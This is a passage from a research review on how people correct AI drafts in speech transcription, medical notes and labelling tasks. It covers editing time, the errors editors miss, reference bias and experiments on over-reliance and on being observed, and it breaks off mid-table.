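For many languages with little training data, the available error rates are for characters rather than words. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) describes a Meta system that transcribes more than 1,600 languages. On read sentences in 81 languages, it got 5.6% of characters wrong, compared with 22.6% for OpenAI's Whisper large-v3. On a test in eight well-resourced languages, the Meta system got 2.4% of characters and 8.0% of words wrong. If the ratio of word errors to character errors were similar in the 81 languages, nearly 20% of words would be wrong, although this ratio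 varies by language. Conversation would probably be harder to transcribe than these read sentences.

### Editing times measured in 2025

Two studies from 2025 timed people correcting machine drafts, but neither had a group that typed from scratch. In Sponholz, Weilinghoff and Schopf (2025), *Halving transcription time*, a doctoral student corrected drafts of 12 German interviews totalling 9 hours and 41 minutes. The drafts had a word error rate of 17.4%, and correction took 2.3 hours per hour of audio. The paper reports savings of 54% to 77% by comparing this with a textbook estimate of 5 to 10 hours of manual transcription for each hour of audio. The student might have typed faster or slower than the textbook assumes, so the size of the saving is uncertain, but some saving is very plausible at that error rate.

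The student took longer to correct interviews with worse drafts, with a correlation of about 0.7 calculated from the published figures. A straight line fitted to the 12 interviews predicts a negative correction time for a perfect draft, so the errors can't be the whole reason. Fast speech and background noise probably made some interviews both hard for the software to transcribe and slow for the student to correct. The researchers also calculated the WER from the student's corrected text, so the more words the student changed, the worse the draft scored.

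The Bambara correctors took 30 to 36 hours per hour of audio, more than ten times as long as the German student. Diarra and colleagues think this was mainly because it is hard to match spoken Bambara to a written form that people seldom use. Six of the nine correctors who answered a survey had been studying Bambara for less than three years. Finding and repairing errors were both slow, but typing is slow too, and an earlier Bambara project needed about 60 hours per hour of audio to transcribe full-length recordings. The drafts may have saved a lot of time, although the two projects used different recordings and software.

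### Where the break-even still matters

*Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025), a paper on live captions, cites the 30% threshold and says current software can reliably meet it. This is true of clear speech in widely spoken languages. Correcting a draft with a 5% WER takes half as long as typing, using the worked example's assumed numbers. Listening and finding errors take up 120 of the 150 seconds, so an error-free draft would save only another 30. To save more, people would have to listen to less of the audio, for example by correcting only chosen segments, which risks leaving errors elsewhere.

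The threshold still matters for conversations in many less-resourced languages and for severe speech disorders. In these cases, an average WER can be a poor guide to what an annotator should do. Across the eight systems that Alsayegh and Masood tested on severe dysarthria, about 10% of utterance transcripts were perfect and 28% had the maximum WER of 100%. An annotator would do best to keep the first group and delete the second, so if a project's software can predict which drafts are bad, the project should decide for each utterance whether to show one.

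Live captioning has a stricter limit, because the editor has to keep up with the speaker. The annotator in the worked example needs two minutes to check a perfect transcript of one minute of speech, and would fall further behind with every sentence. The live-captioning paper cites research that found that correcting captions in real time takes at least three non-expert typists.

A project near the threshold can test whether drafts save time by giving the same annotators randomly chosen clips with and without drafts, and requiring the same final quality. It should look at each annotator's results as well as the average. In *Transcribing Against Time* (2017), 12 transcribers each had 20 minutes to correct machine transcripts, and the fastest changed more than twice as much of the text as the slowest (15.8% against 7.2%). With differences that large, a draft that saves one annotator time could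 easily slow down another.

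## Errors that remain in corrected transcripts

People who correct a machine transcript usually leave some of its mistakes in, and expertise doesn't prevent this. Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026), in *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition*, studied the errors that speech recognition software made on recordings of 13 young men from Bradford and Leicester. To get correct transcripts for comparison, the three researchers, one after another, edited the software's drafts. Early rounds of review missed several errors, despite the researchers' training in phonetics and speech perception.

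The likely cause is priming, in which something a person has just read or heard changes what they hear next. An editor who reads "fifty" just before the speaker says "fifteen" may well hear "fifty". Someone who transcribes from scratch has no draft to prime them to hear the wrong word.

### Why editors miss them

Machine errors are hard to notice when they read fluently, sound like the right word or leave out speech altogether. Here is an invented example of each:

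| | What the speaker said | What the draft contains |
|---|---|---|
| Reads fluently | "He sent it back before I paid." | "He sent it back because I paid." |
| Sounds like the right word | "She takes fifteen milligrams." | "She takes fifty milligrams." |
| Leaves out speech | "I told him, well, I tried to tell him, that the door was locked." | "I told him that the door was locked." |

The sentence reads as well with "because" as with "before", so an editor who is mostly reading has no reason to stop. An editor who listens may still miss "fifty", especially if the speaker swallows the end of the word. The missing words about the door leave no gap on the page, so the editor has to notice speech that has no matching text. In each case, an editor who doesn't restore what the speaker said makes an omission error.

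Harrington and colleagues measured how common such errors are in 65 minutes of speech. The software made 1,341 errors, affecting about 10% of the text. Substitutions made up 59% of them, deletions 37% and insertions 4%. Of the substitutions, 26.5% made sense in context and sounded like the speech but changed the meaning, as when "I did look at that" became "I didn't look at that". There were about 210 of these, or three a minute. About half of all substitutions made no sense in context, and editors presumably catch more of those.

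The longest deletion removed 11 seconds of speech, or around 50 words. About 30% of deletions occurred where the speaker hesitated, repeated something or broke off. People who transcribe from scratch seem to leave out less. Sun, Gao and colleagues at Amazon (2023) found in *HTEC* that deletions made up 42% of machine errors but 28% of human transcribers' errors.

Machine errors can be hard to tell from human ones. *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (2017) describes an informal test in which conference visitors tried to tell human transcripts from machine ones when both contained mistakes. Most had some background in speech processing, but they were right in only 188 of 353 trials (53%), which is no better than guessing. Software has become more fluent since then, so the task is probably no easier now.

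Harrington and colleagues could not make out 69 stretches of their recordings, but the software wrote something for 57 of them. An editor who can't understand the speaker has only the software's guess to go on. The researchers excluded these stretches from their error count.

### How many errors editors catch

The clearest figures come from live captioning, where editors have little time. In *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition*, 60 people in groups of three corrected a German transcript of a ten-minute science video as it played, without being able to pause or rewind.

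On average, the groups reduced the word error rate (WER) from 9.3% to 6.2%, removing about a third of the errors. A correct transcript would have had 1,381 words, so this was about 43 of 128 errors per group, or 14 per editor. The least successful group removed a fifth of the errors and the most successful removed 44%.

The groups used four ways of dividing the work:

| Method | Final WER |
|---|---|
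| Everyone edits the whole text at the same time | 6.2% |
| Each editor hears the audio with a different delay (0, 10 or 20 seconds) | 6.5% |
| Editors take turns with successive chunks | 6.3% |
| Two editors take turns and a third proofreads ten seconds behind | 5.8% |

These differences could easily be due to chance (P = 0.43). Five groups per method could be too few to detect a modest advantage for the proofreader, but no method came close to removing most of the errors.

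Editing also made it harder to follow the video. Editors correctly answered an average of 4 questions about it, compared with 5.5 for people who only watched. Many said they could not follow the content at all. An editor who isn't following the speaker's argument can't use it to notice that "because" should be "before".

Editors with more time still leave errors. *Exploring Methods for the Automatic Detection of Errors in Manual Transcription* (2019) examined 11,903 Mandarin sentences that skilled transcribers had edited. About 15% of the sentences contained a mistake, and the word error rate was 4.1%. Because this rate was measured after editing, we can't use it to work out what share of the original errors the transcribers caught.

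Forensic research comes closer to counting the errors that reviewers catch. Harrington and colleagues cite a pilot study by Harrington and Tompkinson (2026) in which people reviewed machine transcripts of interviews. Fewer than half of the participants corrected wrong place names and pronouns, even though the audio was clear. In a police interview transcript, a wrong pronoun can attribute an action to the wrong person.

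Comparing the WER before and after editing also doesn't show how many correct words editors made wrong. No study appears to have measured separately how often professional speech annotators accept correct words and how often they override wrong ones. The figures for Siemens inspectors therefore have no equivalent in speech annotation.

To measure how many errors remain after correction, researchers could plant errors in transcripts that people had made without a machine draft, then give them to professional annotators as drafts. The planted errors should include fluent substitutions, similar-sounding words and deletions, in proportions like those in real software's output. The researchers could then count how many planted errors the annotators corrected and how many correct words they changed. If a second group transcribed the same recordings without a draft, comparing the two groups would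 show which mistakes came from the draft and which from the difficulty of the speech.

### How a draft favours the system that wrote it

Remaining errors matter more when a project uses the corrected transcript to score speech recognition. The scoring program treats the transcript as correct, so it counts a system's own mistakes as correct wherever the editor missed them.

*A Recorded Debating Dataset* (Mirkin, Jacovi and colleagues, 2017) describes 60 debate speeches whose transcripts began as machine drafts. In the researchers' experience, such drafts can halve transcription time with similar quality. The researchers warn, however, that drafts can introduce bias if an inexperienced or less careful transcriber leaves machine mistakes in place.

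A small example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose systems A and B each get 80 words wrong in a 1,000-word recording, and never the same word. Both have a true WER of 8%. An editor corrects A's draft but misses 20 errors, and the project uses the result as its reference:

- A's 20 surviving errors count as correct, so its measured WER is 6%.
- B's own 80 errors still count against it, and so do the 20 places where B was right and the reference is wrong. Its measured WER is 10%.

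If a corrected transcript still contains system A's errors, scoring against it makes A look much more accurate than an equally accurate system B. If B makes some of the same errors, the gap is smaller, but both systems look more accurate than they are.

Mirkin and colleagues tested 15 candidate transcribers and accepted the nine whose transcripts were at least 98% accurate. A transcriber could still pass with 2% of words wrong, nearly a quarter of the 8.4% word error rate that the speech recognition system averaged on the released speeches.

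They also accepted speakers only if the system's word error rate on their test recordings was below 10%. They measured this against manual transcripts made from the system's drafts, so an error the transcribers missed would have made a speaker seem easier to recognise. The limit also makes the collection an easier test for that system than a random set of debaters would be.

Instructions to editors can also leave subtle errors in place. For *MLS* (2020), a collection of audiobook recordings in eight languages, transcribers checked the text used for testing but corrected only "clear and obvious" errors, to avoid adding their own biases. This rule leaves in the errors that are hardest to find, such as fluent wrong words that sound right.

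One way to avoid the bias is to have people transcribe independently. *Toward Fairness in Speech Recognition* (2022) describes a process in which three annotators each transcribe an utterance. If at least two versions match, that text becomes the reference. If all three differ, a fourth person listens and chooses one or writes another. As long as nobody starts from a machine draft, the reference doesn't favor any system's output, but the project has to pay for at least three transcriptions. Agreement is much weaker evidence of accuracy when the annotators have all corrected the same draft, because they may have missed the same mistake.

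A cheaper precaution is to use drafts from a system the project does not plan to score. Showing annotators drafts from several systems, as Mehendale and colleagues did for Indian languages, should also help, except where all the systems make the same mistake.

### What transcript errors do to training

A system trained on corrected transcripts can learn the errors left in them. In *HTEC*, Sun and colleagues cite an estimate from an earlier paper by Gao and colleagues (2023) that every 1% of extra WER in the training transcripts adds about 2% to the trained system's WER. They use it to explain why human transcription errors are worth correcting.

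The estimate is hard to apply because "1%" and "2%" could each mean percentage points or relative changes. Suppose transcripts with a 5% WER produce a system with a 10% WER, and the transcripts then worsen to 6%:

| Reading of the estimate | System's new WER |
|---|---|
| One extra point in the transcripts raises the system's WER by 2% of its value | 10.2% |
| One extra point in the transcripts adds two points to the system's WER | 12% |
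| Each 1% relative increase in the transcripts' WER raises the system's WER by 2% of its value | About 14% |

The extra harm ranges from trivial to severe, so a project should not use the figure to decide how much to spend on checking.

Another experiment found no clear harm from errors in training transcripts. *Learnings from curating a trustworthy, well-annotated, and useful dataset* (2024) describes a collection of English recordings of people with disordered speech reading prompts aloud. The researchers corrected transcripts where the speaker had said something different from the prompt. Training on the corrected versions improved recognition for some speakers and worsened it slightly for others, with no statistically significant gain across all nine. Correcting the test transcripts did change the measured word error rate.

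This doesn't refute the Amazon estimate. Nine speakers are few, and corrections changed actual words in fewer than 5% of utterances. The kind of error may matter too. People misread prompts in many different ways, so their mistakes may largely cancel out in training, whereas software can repeat the same mistake. In Harrington and colleagues' recordings, the software got "Leicester" wrong 5 times out of 13, writing "less time" or "let's", among other things. If editors regularly missed errors like these, a new system would be trained on repeated examples of the wrong text for the same sound. That would probably do more harm than the same number of scattered errors, but neither paper tests this.

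### Do confidence cues help?

Many speech recognition systems give each word a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1, that estimates how likely the word is to be right. An editing program can underline low-scoring words so that editors know where to listen carefully. Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025) tested this idea in two steps in *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*.

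The researchers first checked how well the scores of nine systems identified errors in English transcripts. Depending on the system, 41% to 55% of the flagged words were wrong, and the flags caught 36% to 64% of the errors. These figures overstate how well the scores would work in practice. The researchers chose the best cutoff for each transcript after seeing the right answers, which an editor could not do. They also left out 7,489 deleted words, because a word missing from the draft has no score.

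In the second step, 36 people corrected German transcripts in real time, without replaying the audio. Underlining words made no detectable difference to how much they reduced the word error rate. The reduction was 47% with no underlining, 48% with about 4% of words underlined and 45% with 13% to 21% underlined.

People were more likely to change errors marked by the lighter underlining than unmarked errors (the odds were 2.6 times as high). If the total number of corrections stayed the same, the underlining may have drawn attention away from unmarked errors, much as misplaced highlights did in the chocolate experiments. But low-confidence errors may be more obvious, in which case people would have corrected them anyway. Comparing corrections of the same words with and without underlining would help distinguish between these explanations.

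Cues can also be audible. Nowrin and Vertanen (2025), in *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors*, had 48 people read sentences aloud, then listen to a synthetic voice reading back what the software had recognised. Participants decided whether the result contained an error:

| Playback | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Normal speed | 80% |
| Always slow | 76% |
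| Slow only when the software was unsure | 85% |
| A beep before uncertain results | 79% |

Slowing only the uncertain results worked significantly better than slowing everything. It also worked better than normal speed, but that difference could be due to chance (P = 0.1). It added only 7% to the total time, so it is worth testing again with more people.

These percentages include sentences that participants correctly recognised as having no errors. When participants had to say where the errors were, they located only 49% of them across all four conditions. They found 62% of deletions, 49% of substitutions and 2% of insertions. They probably did best on deletions because they knew exactly what they had said, a big advantage over an annotator listening to a stranger. Yet 94% agreed that errors were easy to identify at normal speed, which suggests that an editor's confidence in having caught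 every error is a poor guide to whether they have.

Better cues may need more than one system's score. Amazon's tool takes a person's transcript and a machine transcript of the same speech, predicts which of the person's words are wrong, and suggests replacements. Professional annotators who used it reduced their WER by a relative 15.1% without slowing down. The tool can use disagreements between the two transcripts to find likely errors, and the machine transcript is less likely to prime annotators because they supply their own.

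A model that listens to the recording may also find errors that look correct in the transcript. Macháček, Züfle and Klejch (2026) tested this on translated speech in *Automatic Labelling of Speech Translation Errors*. A model with the audio was slightly better than a text-only model at finding errors caused by speech recognition. But both performed only about half as well as people overall, so an editor could not safely skip the unmarked text.

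### Stuttered speech that drafts leave out

Deletions matter most when the project is meant to record the missing sounds. Annotators of stuttered speech mark events such as blocks, where the speaker gets stuck and may make no sound, and prolongations, where the speaker stretches a sound. They also mark repetitions and fillers such as "um". Speech recognition systems usually leave out all of these, partly because the transcripts they are trained on also omit them.

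In *Disability-First AI Dataset Annotation*, Tang, Li and Wu (2026) developed annotation guidelines with speech-language pathologists and people who stutter. In their trials, annotators started from machine transcripts from Otter.ai or Zoom and edited them in Praat, a program for analysing speech. Praat shows the sound wave above the text, and annotators play one marked stretch at a time.

The time marks were as much of a problem as the words. The software marks where it has recognised speech, so a quiet block or the start of a prolongation can fall outside the marked stretch. An annotator who plays only the stretches with text will miss it, however carefully they check the words. One of the pathologists, Kerrigan, described clicking on a supposedly empty segment and finding a very quiet block or prolongation there.

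When four speakers reviewed annotations of their own recordings, two noticed that both versions they saw were missing small sounds such as "uh" and "um". The drafts that annotators started from may have contributed, but Tang and colleagues did not compare them with annotation done from scratch, and brief sounds are easy to miss anyway. Even experienced annotators often disagree about what counts as a stutter, so missed events would be hard to count.

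One remedy is to have annotators listen beyond the marked stretches and check the waveform for sound that has no matching text, though this takes some of the time that the draft saves. Otherwise, the error could repeat itself, with software dropping the stutters, annotators not restoring them, and the next system learning from transcripts without them.

Dropping disfluencies is sometimes correct. The speakers often wanted a smooth transcript for voice commands and text messages, but valued a verbatim one where it would help other people understand stuttering. Annotators need to know which version they are meant to produce before deciding whether a missing "um" is an error.

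### Why accepted medical notes may still be wrong

Many doctors now edit clinical notes written by AI scribes, which record and transcribe their conversations with patients and turn the transcripts into notes. For *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare*, Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin (2026) followed 1,868 physicians in a US hospital network as they gained access to a scribe called Abridge. They report that physicians accepted the vast majority of its notes, with 80% to 90% of the text unchanged.

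That percentage applies only to notes that physicians kept. According to the paper's summary figures, they kept about 29% of the AI's notes and left 83% of the text in those notes unchanged. If the 29% includes months in which a physician didn't use the scribe, the share in active months would still be only about 41%. Physicians presumably discarded many of the drafts they liked least, so the kept notes are probably better than the scribe's output overall.

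Even when physicians kept a note, that doesn't show the text was right. A physician may leave a sentence alone because it is correct, because the mistake in it sounds plausible, or because the next patient is waiting. Aslim and colleagues did not compare the notes with what happened in the appointments, so they can't tell these cases apart.

The acceptance rate also doesn't detect omissions. Suppose a patient mentions getting a rash after taking penicillin, and the AI scribe leaves it out. If the physician notices and adds a sentence about the rash, the acceptance rate is 100% because the AI's text is unchanged. The rate is also 100% if the physician doesn't notice, even though the next doctor to read the note won't learn about the rash from it.

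Physicians' acceptance rate was about 11 percentage points higher after six to twelve months than in their first month. Aslim and colleagues suggest that physicians learned to give the scribe better input, and their recordings did get longer. But physicians might equally have become used to good notes and started checking less. Comparing a random sample of accepted notes with the recordings would help show which happened, but the network would have to do this within the 30 days it keeps recordings and transcripts.

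Vase (2025), in *The Lack of Explainability in Automatic Speech Recognition*, found that a Danish hospital's dictation system started each user's recognition rate at 100% and lowered it only when the user corrected a word. A doctor who never corrected anything would therefore appear to have perfect speech recognition, even if errors remained in the transcripts. One medical secretary said a rate of 97% might just mean that the physician didn't correct much.

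The developer reported accuracy above 95% for the department, but that figure included people who rarely used the system or made few corrections. Vase counted the corrections that three active users made in 220 notes and found accuracy of 92.5% to 94.6%. Any errors these users left uncorrected were still counted as correct words, so the system's true accuracy may have been lower.

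## Effort, attitudes and being watched

Two people can treat the same AI suggestion differently because one finds it more work to override, likes AI more, or worries about how relying on it will look. The experiments on these differences used tables, written quotations, translations and images. Their results apply to factory inspectors and speech annotators only if these workers can also check suggestions against the evidence, overriding takes them about as much effort as it took the participants, and a similar share of the suggestions is wrong. The share matters because a habit that helps when half the suggestions are wrong can do harm when only one in twenty is.

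### When overriding takes more work

Accepting a draft word takes no typing, but replacing it does. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether that extra step discourages people from overriding AI suggestions. In the study, 2,784 crowd workers in the United States checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports but that the researchers had written themselves. Each participant saw ten tables, each with a suggested figure, and marked the figure correct or incorrect. Some randomly chosen participants also had to type the right figure whenever they rejected one.

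The results cover the last seven tables, where four suggestions were wrong and three were right. People who had to type corrections overrode fewer suggestions, so they accepted more of the wrong ones but also rejected fewer of the right ones. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics.

The typing requirement did not lower overall accuracy, although Beck and colleagues stress the extra errors that people accepted. Because accuracy stayed level with four wrong suggestions and three right ones, needless overrides must have fallen by about 1.3 percentage points for every point that over-reliance rose. If 90% of suggestions had been right and both rates had changed by the same amounts, each extra point of over-reliance would have lowered accuracy by 0.1 points, while the drop in needless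 overrides would have raised it by 1.2.

In a factory, the extra work usually comes from rejecting a product, whatever the AI proposed. An inspector who has to fill in a defect report for every rejected board has a reason to approve doubtful ones, including those the AI scored low. This version of the problem is more worrying because it lets defects through.

Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the suggestions and another enter the corrections. In speech annotation, the person entering a correction would have to listen to the passage again, which could easily take longer than the typing.

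Lack of effort can't be the only reason people missed errors. Participants caught 82% of figures with a spelling mistake or an invented value, and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that they needed to understand the project's rules to spot, and trying harder doesn't help someone who misunderstands those rules.

This may also be why a bonus for accuracy made no difference. Half of the participants could win £0.75, on top of £1.95, for being among the most accurate 10%, but they were no more accurate than the rest. A larger bonus might have worked, since this one was worth only 7.5 pence to someone with an average chance of winning.

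Early AI errors had no detectable effect either. The first three suggestions were all wrong for some participants and all correct for others, but the two groups handled the next seven about equally well. Since everyone then saw four wrong suggestions, a good first impression may not have lasted long enough to matter.

### Sceptics catch more errors and make more

A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those with more negative attitudes caught more of the wrong figures but also rejected more of the right ones, and they were more accurate overall. In the journal version of the paper, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) call attitudes the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of demographic factors.

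The experiment favoured sceptics, though, because it had four wrong suggestions for every three right ones. At that ratio, scepticism reduces total errors if each extra percentage point of needless overrides comes with more than 0.75 extra points of wrong suggestions caught. At Siemens, where needless overrides already caused most of the errors, each would have to come with more than 39 extra points. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a factory with accurate software should hire sceptics.

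It is also unclear whether scepticism itself made people more accurate. Participants came with their own attitudes, and the sceptics may have been better at reading tables. The experiment had no group working without suggestions, which would have helped to test this. Participants who had not taken the survey performed much like those favourable to AI, so a project that recruits crowd workers without asking about attitudes may get people who accept suggestions fairly readily.

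### More confidence but no more speed

Suggestions can make annotators more confident in their work without making them faster. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment with 410 annotators and more than 7,000 annotations. The main part used 200 quotations from community conversations in New York about health and vaccination. Five people labelled each quotation with any of 20 themes that applied, such as mistrust of vaccines or advice from family and friends. Some annotators worked without suggestions, while others saw labels proposed by OpenAI's GPT-4, either as text beside the quotation or already highlighted on the answer form.

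Annotators took an average of 54 seconds per quotation without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with them. Those with suggestions also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were, which may explain the extra time, but there was no sign that suggestions saved time. Annotators with suggestions reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the task, but their results on simple comprehension questions did not detectably change.

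In other labelling tasks, AI suggestions have saved only a little time or helped some people more than others. In *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting* (2025), people labelled the roles that words play in a scene, such as buyer and seller. Suggestions cut the time per sentence only slightly, but people made more annotations, and more varied ones. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025) reports that some video annotators worked faster with suggestions, especially after practice, and that they saved time mainly on deciding how to divide up the video. Speech annotators also must decide where each stretch of talk begins and ends, so suggested time marks might save them time even where suggested labels don't.

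What changed most in the New York experiment was the labels themselves:

| | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five annotators chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five annotators chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's F1 score against the annotators' majority labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |

The F1 score combines the share of the model's labels that are in the reference with the share of the reference's labels that the model found. A perfect score is 1. The score in the right-hand column comes from the group that saw suggestions as plain text. GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns, so the entire rise from 0.47 to 0.79 came from the change in the reference. The same bias favours a speech recognition system when its own corrected drafts serve as the correct transcript.

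The shift can also change a study's conclusions. Without suggestions, the majority found that people based vaccine decisions on data in 4 of the 200 quotations, compared with 19 when text suggestions were shown.

Some of the added labels may be right, since an annotator with 20 themes to consider can easily overlook one, and a suggestion may be a useful reminder. Or the annotators may have accepted labels that were merely plausible. To find out, a project could give experts the disputed labels without saying which group had chosen them. Either way, it should keep some items that people labelled without suggestions and use only those to evaluate the model.

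Labelling the emotion in a voice involves similar judgement, so speech annotators could plausibly drift towards a model's labels in the same way. The effect is probably weaker in transcription, where there is usually one right answer.

### Why agreement can rise without accuracy

Many annotation projects judge quality by how often annotators agree. But annotators who start from the same suggestion may agree only because they accepted the same mistakes, as can happen with corrected transcripts.

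Suppose two annotators each get 80% of yes-or-no items right, and their mistakes are unrelated. They are both right on 64% of items and both wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%. If they instead accept every suggestion from a model that is right 70% of the time, they agree on every item, but their accuracy falls to 70%.

*AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, 2024) describes a real case in which agreement rose but the effect on accuracy is harder to determine. Twenty-one professional translators evaluated German translations of short English passages by marking errors and then scoring each passage from 0 to 100. With AI assistance, a system based on GPT-4 marked likely errors first, and the translators could remove, change or add marks.

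| | Without AI marks | With AI marks |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds per marked error | 71 | 31 |
| Seconds per passage | 58 | 52 |
| Marked errors per passage | 0.45 | 1.63 |
| Correlation between two annotators' scores | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Correlation between scores calculated from their marks | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The time per marked error fell by more than half, but the time per passage fell by only about 10%. Most of the apparent gain comes from dividing a similar amount of time by many more marks, most of which the AI supplied. (The 71 seconds must be a different kind of average, since 58 divided by 0.45 is 129.) Someone paying for a fixed number of passages would save 6 seconds on each.

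Zouhar and colleagues acknowledge that the pre-filled marks explain the higher agreement between scores calculated from marks. They consider agreement between the annotators' own scores better evidence of quality, because the AI did not assign those scores. But annotators saw the same marks just before scoring, and the average score was about five points lower with the marks than without, so the marks probably influenced these scores too. Annotators who repeated the work two months later also agreed with themselves more when they had AI marks, probably partly because they saw the same marks again.

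Two other results are more informative because they don't depend on agreement between annotators who saw the same AI marks. Annotators' scores matched a separate expert evaluation of the same passages somewhat better with the marks than without them. The researchers also inserted nonsense into some translations and left it unmarked. Annotators caught 71% of these planted errors with AI assistance and 56% without it, so the marks did not stop them from checking the unmarked text.

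This is encouraging, but nonsense is easy to notice. One altered sentence, about a postponed meeting, mentioned squirrels. The mistakes editors miss in transcripts tend to read fluently, and annotators might well miss more of those if the AI had left them unmarked. When the AI marked nothing in a passage, annotators added no marks 88% of the time. Zouhar and colleagues take this to mean that the AI missed few errors, but the figure could be the same if annotators simply trusted unmarked passages.

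The planted errors also briefly lowered trust. Annotators accepted 84% of the AI's marks in the document just before a planted error and 73% in the one just after. In the emissions experiment, early errors had no such effect, possibly because the crowd workers noticed fewer of them or because the results were an average over all seven later tables.

The shared marks may also have favoured GPT-4, which supplied them and was one of the translation systems being evaluated. Annotators who were given the marks ranked it first. Zouhar and colleagues see this as a sign of bias and suggest drawing the marks from two different models.

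### Being watched

People may reject a suggestion they expect to be right because accepting it would look bad. Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested this with 450 freelancers hired through Upwork. Each worker identified the main object in each of 50 blurred images, choosing from 16 categories. They answered first, and if the AI's answer differed, they could keep their own or switch. Almog told them that the AI was right 85% of the time.

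The job paid $10, and 30% of the workers would get an offer to repeat it for $20. A personnel specialist's scores would influence who got an offer. The specialist would see every worker's final accuracy and, for two thirds of them, also how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew what the specialist would see, and that the specialist was to judge only how accurate they would be at the same AI-assisted task.

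| | Reliance hidden | Reliance visible |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, all images | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched when the AI disagreed | 64% | 56% |
| Final accuracy | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| Workers who at least matched the AI's 85% | 24.7% | 18.5% |

The first three differences are statistically significant at the 1% level. Workers whose reliance was visible spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate. Their extra overrides of the AI's suggestions were also about as good as random ones. Almog checked this by randomly cancelling 14% of the switches made by workers whose reliance was hidden. This cut those workers' average gain from the AI from 23.8 to 20.4 percentage points, almost exactly the 20.3 points gained by workers whose reliance was visible.

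Almog explains the behaviour with a simple model. Let p be the worker's chance of being right and κ the AI's. To be as accurate as possible, the worker should switch whenever

p < κ.

If the worker expects the evaluator to penalise each switch as much as a loss of λ in accuracy, the worker gets the best score by switching only when

p < κ − λ.

When κ is 85% and λ is 10 percentage points, a worker who is 80% sure keeps their own answer, even though the AI's answer is more likely to be right.

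To find out what workers feared, Almog let them choose a trait for the employer to praise in public feedback. Among workers whose reliance on the AI had been hidden, most chose effort and 11.9% chose confidence in their own judgement. The share choosing confidence was 25.8% among workers told that the feedback would also show whether they had used the AI more than average, which suggests that they worried about seeming unsure of themselves. But Almog had also reminded this second group that heavy AI use might concern future employers and that the chosen trait could help, which may have caused some of the difference. In a later questionnaire without that choice, workers rated confidence as the most important trait to show in AI-assisted work and the least important in general.

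Some workers were reassured that the specialist already knew about their strong record on the platform, but they switched no more often than the others whose reliance was visible. Several said that the reassurance raised expectations, which they tried to meet by using the AI less.

Their fear of a penalty was realistic, at least if other evaluators think as they do. When rehired workers scored one another's records, they took off about 0.36 points for each percentage point of AI reliance and added 1 point for each percentage point of accuracy, so three switches to the AI lowered a score slightly more than one wrong answer did. They penalized reliance even though they were told to predict accuracy with the AI and earned more if they paired up with someone accurate. They may have reasoned that, of two people with the same final accuracy, the one who switched less was probably better without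 help.

The chance of more work may not be the only motive. An earlier version of the paper, Almog (2025), describes a companion study in which people used the AI less when others could see it, even though being seen had no financial consequences.

A factory that records every override similarly makes reliance visible. If inspectors know that a supervisor will see how often they accepted the AI's verdicts, some may override correct ones to look independent. The supervisor could instead look at how many defects each inspector caught and how many good products they rejected. In speech annotation, a project that counts edits might encourage people to change words that were already right, although Almog's experiment doesn't test this.

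### Knowing your own ability

To tell when to defer to an AI, people need some idea of how good they are themselves. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, measured how much this matters. They asked 732 people to judge how likely it was that the person in each of 160 photographs was over 21. Two thirds of the participants saw an AI's estimate for half of the photographs. These participants knew that the AI was better than the average person but worse than the best.

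The researchers compared each participant's confidence with their accuracy when judging photographs without AI help. Someone who is 75% sure on average but right only 65% of the time is overconfident by 10 percentage points. A gap closer to zero means better calibration. About 80% of participants were overconfident when working without AI.

The AI raised average accuracy by 6.9 points, from about 65.5%, and helped people with low ability more than those with high ability. Among people of equal ability, those with calibration one standard deviation better gained an extra 1.4 points. People who were bad at the task and knew it gained the most, nearly 10 points.

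Less confident participants did relatively badly when the AI was wrong, which suggests over-reliance, while more confident ones did relatively badly when it was right, which suggests under-reliance. In Almog's model, an overconfident worker overestimates p and so keeps too many of their own answers, even when nobody is watching.

Even with AI help, 68% of people were less accurate than the AI alone. Caplin and colleagues estimate that the AI narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker performers (the 75th and 25th percentiles) from 5.8 points to 3.9, and that perfect calibration would have narrowed it to 2.3. They calculated the 2.3 figure without testing it, since nobody in the experiment received calibration training. People with good calibration may also differ in other ways that help them use AI.

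The participants never found out which of their answers were right, so they had little chance to correct a mistaken view of their ability. The same is often true of inspectors and annotators. An employer could mix boards with known defects or recordings with verified transcripts into the normal work, then show workers their own accuracy alongside the AI's. Whether this would help them make better decisions about overriding the AI needs testing.

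### Warnings that the AI makes mistakes

Telling people that an AI can be wrong is much cheaper than training them, but it has had mixed results. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, ran three experiments with an invented medical task. Participants classified pictures of tissue by whether they had more dark or light cells. A simulated AI gave advice on 60 pictures and was wrong on 10, all with the same 60-to-40 split between the two colours. Participants then classified 25 more pictures without the AI.

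The table shows error rates on pictures with the split that the AI always got wrong. The figures for the second experiment are averages of two similar groups.

| Experiment | Message about the AI | Errors with AI advice | Errors afterwards, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
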